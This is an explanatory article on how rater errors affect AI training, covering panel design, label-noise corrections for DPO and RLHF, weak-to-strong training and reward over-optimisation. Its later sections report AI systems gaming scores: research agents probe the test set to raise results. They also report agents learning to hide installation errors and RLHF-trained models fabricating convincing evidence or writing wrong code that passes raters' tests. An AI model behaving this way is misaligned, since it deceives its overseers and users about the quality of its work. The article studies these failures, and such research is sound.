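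The developer can avoid most of those false alarms by having someone check each objection before acting on it. Checking one alleged error is usually much quicker than searching the whole report. Some objections will turn out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that 18.2% of the concrete criticisms were clearly refuted by the paper being criticised. An AI model made that judgement using the final versions of the papers, so authors may already have fixed some of the problems.

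A shared checklist can also lead more reviewers to notice the same issues. Liu and colleagues built one from past criticisms and had an AI model fill it in for each paper. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist reduced the squared error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Error was measured as distance from the average score that all eligible reviewers would give without the checklist, so a mistake common to most reviewers would not count. But a checklist can distract all the reviewers from the same unlisted problem. It helps only if it reduces random variation by more than the square of the shared bias it adds.

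### Independent votes or discussion

Discussion lets a reviewer who has found a decisive fact tell the others, but it also lets one persuasive person spread a mistake. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time on their own, but four of them each have a 30% chance of adopting the fifth's answer. The majority is then right 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% if everyone votes independently. In a very large panel where everyone else has the same 30% chance of copying one rater, the majority would almost always agree with that rater, so it would be right only about 70% of the time.

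In the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees agreed only slightly more after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586. Some authors put more effort into answering the friendlier committee, which may have hidden a small benefit from discussion. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), who found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

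Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about summaries far more often after discussing them. Discussion can make members of a group agree with each other without making them agree more with other groups. Discussion should help most when someone can point to evidence, such as a sentence that contradicts the summary. A developer can keep the benefits of both independent rating and discussion by recording each rater's verdict and reasons before the discussion, then letting raters change their verdicts when they see a specific reason to.

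### A senior adjudicator or another vote

When two raters disagree, a developer can ask a third rater or a more experienced adjudicator. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of items. If a third rater of the same skill settles those disagreements, accuracy rises to 78.4%. If an adjudicator who is right 85% of the time settles them, it rises to 84.7%. The adjudicator would reach 85% by judging every item alone, so sending them only the disagreements saves more than half of their time and lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

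This assumes that disputed items are no harder than the rest. An adjudicator who is right on only 70% of the disputed items adds no more than the third rater would. The adjudicator also never sees the 9% of items on which both raters are wrong, and that figure rises when raters tend to make the same mistakes. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

Seniority does not guarantee consistency. In 2021, senior area chairs and the conference chairs helped choose which NeurIPS papers to highlight in talks. Two committees chose from the same 882 papers. One selected 29 and the other 25, with three in common, so they disagreed only 8% less than they would have by chance. Picking the most interesting papers is more subjective than finding errors, so adjudicators might do better on factual disputes.

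An adjudicator should preferably not have taken a side already. After the experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, sided with their own committee in 45%, and sided with the other committee in 7%.

### Combining specialists who can only rule things out

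Some questions span more fields than any one rater knows. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, presented at ICLR in 2026, use such answers to estimate how often a model is right:

1. Write each question as a choice between K options, each belonging to one specialist's field.
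2. Pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the right answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is now known. If they say no, one wrong option is known.
4. Among the questions with a "no", count how often the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out.

When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options. A wrong option picked at random will match the model's choice once in K − 1 times. The model's accuracy is therefore

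1 − (K − 1) × (share of model answers ruled out)

With four options and 10% of answers ruled out, the model's estimated overall accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. An individual answer that the specialist did not rule out may still be wrong. To settle a single question by elimination, the developer would have to consult more of the specialists.

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right answer, so the method needs more labels. If each question has K options and the model's true accuracy is A, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A labels that each rule out one option. That is about 3.9 labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

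Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard exam collections. On four-option medical questions, estimates of the model's score from 300 ruled-out options per run averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score on the full set. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, the average estimate was 77.0%, close to the true 78.0%, but individual runs varied by about 12 points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with nine times as many ruled-out options reduced the typical error from 2.4 points to 1.8. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the typical error from ruled-out options alone was about 16 points.

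The team also used the estimates to guide two programs that search for better ways of organising a model's work, such as having it write a review before it answers. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. The team tried two guiding scores, the raw share of answers not ruled out and the corrected accuracy, and reported the better result, which makes the method look somewhat stronger. The correction cannot change which of two systems scores higher on the same labels, so the gaps between results from the two scores, as large as 61.6% against 67.8%, may come mostly from luck in the search.

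Yin and colleagues generated every "no" from the known answers, without human specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but do not measure how well specialists would do. They point to existing methods for handling biased and mistaken labels but did not test them.

Even a modest error rate would distort the estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and specialists fail to recognise a case from their own field 15% of the time. About 5% of the ruled-out options would then be right answers. The model often chooses those right answers, so its estimated accuracy would fall to about 61%. A specialist who wrongly says yes would instead add a wrong answer to the set of supposedly known answers.

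The estimate also fails if specialists choose which option to rule out. Suppose the same model picks a tempting wrong option 20% of the time, a less tempting one 8% and an absurd one 2%. If specialists always rule out the absurd option, the formula gives an accuracy of 94%. If they always rule out the tempting one, it gives 40%. The developer's software should therefore choose which option specialists assess, and they should not skip the ones they find hard.

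## Training on ratings that contain mistakes

While a panel combines several verdicts on the same output, training combines verdicts on thousands of different outputs, most of which only one rater has judged. If the raters' mistakes cancel out across those outputs, the trained model can end up more accurate than the raters.

Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of summaries in which one summary contradicts the original post, and they pick the faithful summary about 7,000 times. A reward model that can recognise contradictions will learn that they make a summary less likely to win, and it can then score the faithful summary higher nearly every time. The 3,000 or so wrong labels do little harm as long as they share no pattern that the model could learn instead.

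A test against further choices by the same raters would hide this improvement, since even a perfect model would match only 70% of them.

### Random flips and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models turn two scores into a preference using the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability P that a rater prefers output A to output B, based only on the gap between the two outputs' scores.

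Suppose raters record the wrong choice at random a share e of the time. The label favours A if the rater prefers A and records it correctly, which has probability (1 − e)P, or prefers B and slips, which has probability e(1 − P). Adding the two gives

recorded preference for A = e + (1 − 2e)P

With 30% of labels flipped, a true 80% preference for A over B appears as 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62%. A still beats B, as it would at any flip rate below one half, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 12. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. Because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, distinguishing the smaller lead from chance takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

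| Labels flipped | A true 80% preference appears as | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 45% | 53% | 100 times |

Flips also distort how much better one output seems than another. If 30% of ratings are flipped, a 99% preference appears as about 70%. The gap between the two outputs' scores falls from 4.6 to 0.8, while the gap for an 80% preference falls from 1.4 to 0.5. A dangerous answer may then score only a little lower than a clumsy one. In RLHF, smaller gaps also make the penalty for moving away from the starting model relatively stronger, so training changes the model less.

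### Correcting the training loss for flips

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO gives each answer the score β · log(p / q), where p and q are the answer's probabilities under the current model and its starting version. RLHF subtracts this same quantity as a penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two answers' scores into a preference, P, for the answer the rater chose, and training minimises the loss, −log P. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that ordinary DPO with unlimited data learns the recorded preference, 62% in the example, instead of the true 80%.

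If the developer knows the flip rate, they can remove its expected effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss for each label with

[(1 − e) · L(label as given) − e · L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Here L is the ordinary loss. Suppose the model gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is then 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one. At e = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.82 for a correct label and 2.65 for a flipped one. Since 70% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.22. This average equals the ordinary loss on a correct label, although neither corrected value does on its own.

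An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, which can stop it from memorising individual mistakes, but also moves the learned preference further from the truth. In the example, smoothing would turn the recorded 62% into about 55%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large, a small and old language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They set the true preferences for 10,000 training pairs using a separate program that scores sentiment from 0 to 1. They kept only pairs with clearly different scores and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. In RLHF, correcting the reward model's loss raised the score from 0.78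 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

This test suited the method, because the flips were random and the researchers knew their rate. A developer has to estimate the rate, for example from reference questions. If the true rate is e and the developer assumes e′, the average loss becomes

[(1 − e − e′) · L(true label) + (e − e′) · L(true label reversed)] / (1 − 2e′)

Underestimating the flip rate is usually safer than overestimating it. An underestimate leaves some of the flips uncorrected. If the recorded preference is 62% and the developer assumes 20% flips when the true rate is 30%, the model learns a preference of 70%. An overestimate makes the model too confident. Assuming 35% flips turns the same 62% into 90%, and assuming 40% turns it into 110%. No model can express a preference above 100%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart without reaching a best value.

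Treating disagreement as error has a similar effect. If 38% of users really prefer B, a correction that assumes 30% of ratings are flipped will reduce the estimated share to 20%.

Even with the right rate, the correction enlarges the updates from wrong labels as well as right ones. Liang and colleagues point out that ordinary DPO already makes its largest updates where a label contradicts the model's current ranking of two responses. Such a label may teach the model something, but it may also be a mistake. Their method makes smaller updates when the contradiction is strong and periodically drops the labels with the highest loss. They report that the win rate of the resulting models fell by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the labels. Like the filters that remove dissenting raters, this method can drop correct labels.

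### How much random error training can tolerate

Early experiments showed that the share of wrong ratings alone does not predict the damage. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons in Atari games. This error rate was tolerable in some games, but stray mistakes contributed to the failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulated raters with language models, flipping 25% of labels was enough to induce over-optimisation.

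Reward models often keep ranking answers correctly even when many more labels are flipped. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) trained four kinds of reward model on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probability they gave the preferred answer moved towards 50% but mostly stayed above it, as the Bradley-Terry calculation implies.

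Those percentages overstate how well the models withstood the flipped labels. If a reward model is right on 70% of pairs at best, random guessing would be right on 50%, which is 71% of that accuracy. A model that kept 79% would be right on about 55% of pairs, so it would have lost most of its advantage over chance. The datasets also contained mistakes before the researchers added any, so the true flip rates probably differed from 30%.

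Collecting more labels does not always make up for flipped ones. Shen and colleagues found that training on more comparisons from the same dataset often did not improve results on a separate test of reward models, and sometimes made them worse. On safety questions, 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset were more useful than 140,000 from a general one. A developer who needs six times as many labels should therefore check that the additional comparisons cover the kinds of outputs the reward model will judge.

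The effect of rating mistakes also depends on how distinct the better and worse answers are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a simplified case in which items form two groups that call for opposite answers. With N comparisons, the trained model's error can stay close to zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin proportional to √(log N / N). Increasing N from 10,000 to a million cuts that margin to about an eighth. But the margin is wider when items within each group vary more, so the model then needs many more labels to tolerate the same flip rate.

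The result covers DPO and several related methods, and applies to models trained for a limited number of steps. It is less informative about long answers, because the analysis represents each choice by a single word. The researchers also tested models on yes-or-no statements about personality and beliefs. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell faster for some subjects than for others.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their starting point is a simple selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ, the best of n random answers exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log n). A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so the improvement cannot exceed

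σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is how far training may move the model from its starting version, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. When the data are the limit, going from 1,000 relevant answers to a million increases the largest possible improvement by only about 41%. Raising K further then adds optimisation without adding information about which answers are good, which is how over-optimisation starts.

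Flipped labels do not change this ceiling, but a developer needs more comparisons to get near it. To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. It compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the large model's true ranking. The smaller models' best improvement still grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), although the fit was a little looser than without noise.

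These flips were milder than flipping 33.6% of labels uniformly at random. The researchers drew each noisy label from the Bradley-Terry formula, so mistakes were most common between answers of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one matters little. The good fit also does not show that the noise was harmless, because the curve can keep its shape even if every point on it is lower.

### Why errors on hard items do more harm

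People make more mistakes on hard items, and those mistakes often have serious consequences. A rater who cannot tell which of two tax rules applies may think two answers are equally good, even if following one would lead to a large fine.

Suppose raters are wrong on 20% of comparisons. If the mistakes are spread evenly, a model with enough labels can learn the right answer to every comparison. Now suppose raters are wrong on 5% of the easier three quarters of comparisons and 65% of the hardest quarter. The average error rate is still 20%, but most labels on hard comparisons are wrong. A model that learns the majority label for each kind of comparison will be right only 75% of the time, compared with 80% for its raters. More labels from the same raters will reinforce these errors.

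The damage can be serious even if raters do slightly better than chance on hard items. If raters get 12% of the easier three quarters wrong and 44% of the hardest quarter, the average error rate is again 20%. Learning the hard comparisons would then take about 70 times as many labels as it would without mistakes, but someone using the average error rate would estimate only 2.8 times as many. Developers who measure raters' accuracy should therefore measure it separately for easy and hard items.

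Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected loss on an item as

(1 − ρ) · loss on the true label + ρ · loss on wrong labels

where ρ is the chance that a rater gets that item wrong. When ρ is high, reducing the loss mostly means learning the wrong label. If the errors also follow a feature such as length, training can exploit that feature to raise the score.

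Pan and colleagues used software called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in five public datasets were wrong. The estimates ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 48% for SHP, a dataset of human preferences, with Anthropic's HH-RLHF at 39%. These figures are rough because Cleanlab flags labels that look implausible given the rest of the data. It can therefore flag a reasonable minority opinion or miss a mistake that raters make consistently.

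The researchers propose training on only a chosen fraction of the labels, leaving out those that contradict the labels on similar items. This works well if mistakes are scattered among correct labels. On the hardest quarter in the example, however, correct labels are the minority, so the method could discard them and keep the mistakes. Improving the raters would help more there than improving the filtering.

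### Training a strong model on a weak judge's labels

A model may still get hard items right if it can apply a rule it learned from easier ones. For instance, a reward model that can already apply tax law might learn from simple cases that raters want correct advice, then recognise correct advice in cases the raters got wrong. Weak-to-strong training tries to use this by training a more capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable judge, the teacher.

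Researchers usually report the result as the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 72% has recovered 12 of the 30 points between them, or 0.4 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure requires correct labels, so a developer can calculate it only on tasks that somebody can already check.

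Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the measure at OpenAI. They used small models as stand-ins for human judges:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the teacher.
2. Train a larger model on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the ceiling.
4. Test all three on examples with known answers.

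The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The team tested them on chess puzzles, on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and on 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Results were weakest for human preferences, the task that matters most in RLHF, where students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were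 90%, recovering 10% of the gap would make the student right 63% of the time.

The team tried several remedies, none of which worked in every setting. One added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, the added term did slightly worse than ordinary training. In chess, training a chain of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, worked better than going straight from the smallest to the largest. This helped little on the language tasks and did nothing for preferences.

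### Why a student copies or ignores its teacher's errors

Training rewards the student for matching the teacher, so the student copies many of the teacher's mistakes, though not all of them. Suppose the student in the 72% example keeps all 60 of its teacher's correct answers out of 100 and corrects 12 of the 40 errors. It still copies the other 28 errors, so it agrees with its teacher on 88 answers. Burns and colleagues also found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right.

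A student model can avoid learning its teacher's mistakes if it already represents the task well internally. A large language model has trained on enough text to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones before it sees any weak labels, so the labels mainly identify which distinction the developer wants. That distinction fits most of the labels, while learning the teacher's scattered mistakes would take many more examples. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to memorise.

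Students are more likely to copy mistakes that follow a simple pattern. If a teacher always prefers the longer answer, a student can easily learn "longer is better", which may fit the teacher's labels more closely than "correct is better". With unlimited training data, a student trained only to match its teacher would reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

Stopping early can therefore help. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues estimated that stopping at the best moment would recover about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 points more on language tasks. But they found that moment by checking the correct labels, which a developer would not have. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on unseen examples gave a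 smaller gain.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports these findings with theory. Its bounds show that the student is limited by the teacher's accuracy and calibration, which is how well the teacher's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also warns against training too long on the teacher's labels. In a related case, where the models predict numbers or probabilities, the student can outperform the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, but only under certain assumptions. A developer therefore cannot treat every disagreement as an improvement.

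### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that used AI agents to look for better ways to train on weak labels. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, shared their findings and recovered 0.97. The agents used 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

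One simple method the agents came up with trained the student first on the half of the labels in which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller updates. It recovered 0.68. Another of their methods, which recovered 0.78, resembles the Dawid-Skene method. It estimates how the teacher's correct and false approval rates vary from item to item, combines each label with the student's own initial view, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then uses the trained student to re-estimate the teacher's error rates.

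The agents also found ways to raise their scores without getting better at the task. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, bypassing both teacher and student. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

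The score of 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents repeatedly checked their work against the test set, and in 800 hours they had far more chances to find something that fitted it than two people had in a week. Removing the correct labels from the agents' workspace did not prevent this, because the scores revealed information about the labels.

The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, while a second one worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that had recovered 0.78, using Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They think the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because they had asked it only for a one-word choice. They did not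 try the 0.97 method on Claude Sonnet 4.

### How a small model differs from a human judge

These experiments use a small model in place of a person, and the two may make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a powerful model trained on human writing will probably have a detailed representation of how people judge things. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for it to copy than the unusual mistakes of a small model. A student model that doesn't copy a weak model's errors might still learn to predict which wrong answers a tired rater would approve.

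The tasks in these experiments may also be unusually easy to learn from weak labels. Large models have been trained on many examples of people solving language problems and discussing good answers, so a few poor labels may be enough to bring out abilities they already have. A future model might have abilities that no human has written about, and those could be harder to bring out. If so, the performance gap recovered on today's tasks would overestimate how well weak labels would work for that model.

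People also give less information with each label, because they usually just pick an answer. The small models in Burns and colleagues' language tasks gave a probability for every answer, and several of the agents' methods relied on the teacher's confidence to decide which labels to trust. A developer could ask raters how sure they are, but would need to check that they are more confident when they are right.

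The experiments may understate what a strong model could learn from a well-organised group of people. A human rater can look up a tax rule, ask a colleague or decline to judge, and a developer can send the hardest cases to a specialist. None of the experiments gave the small teachers these options.

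## Detecting when a model learns to please its raters instead of being right

Training a model changes the outputs that raters judge next, so a rater's error rates on the old model's outputs may not hold for the new model's. If training makes the model produce more of whatever raters like, its wrong answers can become harder to reject, and raters can approve more outputs even though fewer are right.

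### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose raters like answers that sound confident.

1. Raters approve confident answers more readily, perhaps because right answers are confident somewhat more often than wrong ones.
2. The reward model learns from their choices that confident wording wins. This is often easier to learn than correctness, because the wording is there in the text, while correctness may depend on facts the reward model lacks.
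3. Training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, so it starts to write confidently whether or not it is right.
4. More of its wrong answers now sound confident, so raters approve more of them.

Suppose raters approve 20% of hesitant wrong answers and 60% of confident wrong ones. If a quarter of the wrong answers are confident before training, the false approval rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If three quarters are confident after training, it is 0.5. The rate rises because more of the wrong answers are confident, even though raters are no more careless with either kind than before.

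Accuracy can fall at the same time, because the reward model may score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one. Suppose training lowers the share of right outputs from 80% to 75%, and raters go from approving 30% of wrong outputs to approving 50%, while still approving 90% of right ones. The overall approval rate then rises from 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 80%.

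A developer who watches only the approval rate will think the model has improved by two points. Correcting the approval rate with the old error rates makes the mistake larger, because it gives an estimated accuracy of 83%. Meanwhile, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved has risen from 6% to 12.5%.

### Over-optimisation

The danger grows as training optimises harder for the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as this happens. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring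 of n answers (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the curve using d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average over the optimised model's answers of log(p / q), the quantity that RLHF penalises. The true score is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

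Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would lose about a third of that peak gain. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

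Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length in answers far longer than any it has seen. Simple random error cannot explain the fall. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would keep rising with the score.

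Later studies found the same pattern in other training methods. DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling which implies that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Under this rule, a developer using best-of-n with ten times as many comparisons can choose from roughly ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with full reinforcement learning. They also cite studies in which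 combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help much in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the stand-in for the rater was right by definition. The experiments therefore measure how badly a reward model can misrepresent its raters' judgments, but not how badly raters can misjudge an output. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study and mention a robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball. Collecting fresh ratings during training should reduce the reward model's errors about its raters, because the new reward model will have been trained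 on the new kinds of output. Fresh ratings would not have helped with the robot hand, because raters would have approved the same trick again.

### When raters see only part of the work

An AI can hide a failure without planning to deceive if raters do not see everything it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. Raters see only a log of the agent's work. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages are hidden. If the installation fails with error messages hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it.

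An example with invented values shows why the agent learns to hide errors. Suppose the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, and skipping CUDA 0. A hidden failure is worth −8 because the user does not know anything needs fixing. On average, installing normally is then worth 0.5, and installing with errors hidden is worth −1.

A rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log has to guess what happened. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, that log seems worth −0.8 to them. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 2.6 on average, so training will teach the agent to hide them. Raters would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5% before normal installation looked better.

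Raters can also be too suspicious. In a second example, another package normally prints no message when it installs successfully, so raters tend to assume the agent skipped it. The agent learns to prove it did the work by printing a long log that nobody wants to read.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". They prove that if RLHF prefers an agent that is not the best, that agent must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one. The proof also covers DPO. It assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose, with some random error, according to what they believe happened. It also assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. In small simulations, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and with four exceptions in the second.

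### Human raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model makes people worse at judging its answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. Each task used 250 questions, and raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

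The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The researchers thought this was a fair imitation of human checking because people in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

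| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, easy tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate in any version. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers to the reading questions less accurately than chance. If about half of the answers were right both before and after training, the figures for that version also imply that raters became less likely to approve right answers, so the rise in false approvals may not be the only harm.

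Carelessness does not seem to explain the change. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the version.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched halfway. The programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater came up with. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the earlier model's program was easier to recognize as wrong. The new programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests.

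For comparison, the researchers trained other models by rewarding correctness itself. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The team then tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier based on a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on these models, although a similar one had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

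### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may explain much of the original paper's result. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, both answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

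The model also saw very little of the story during training, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

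The critics reran the reading task with the general reward model, without human raters. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read the whole story, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tested their new set-up without the text that had been missing originally. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the change of model or the added reasoning also mattered.

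They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they find the risk plausible, especially for future models. But they doubt whether ordinary RLHF would produce effects as large as those in the original study. They did not repeat the human ratings, the version with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, so nobody has yet retested the study's main error rates.

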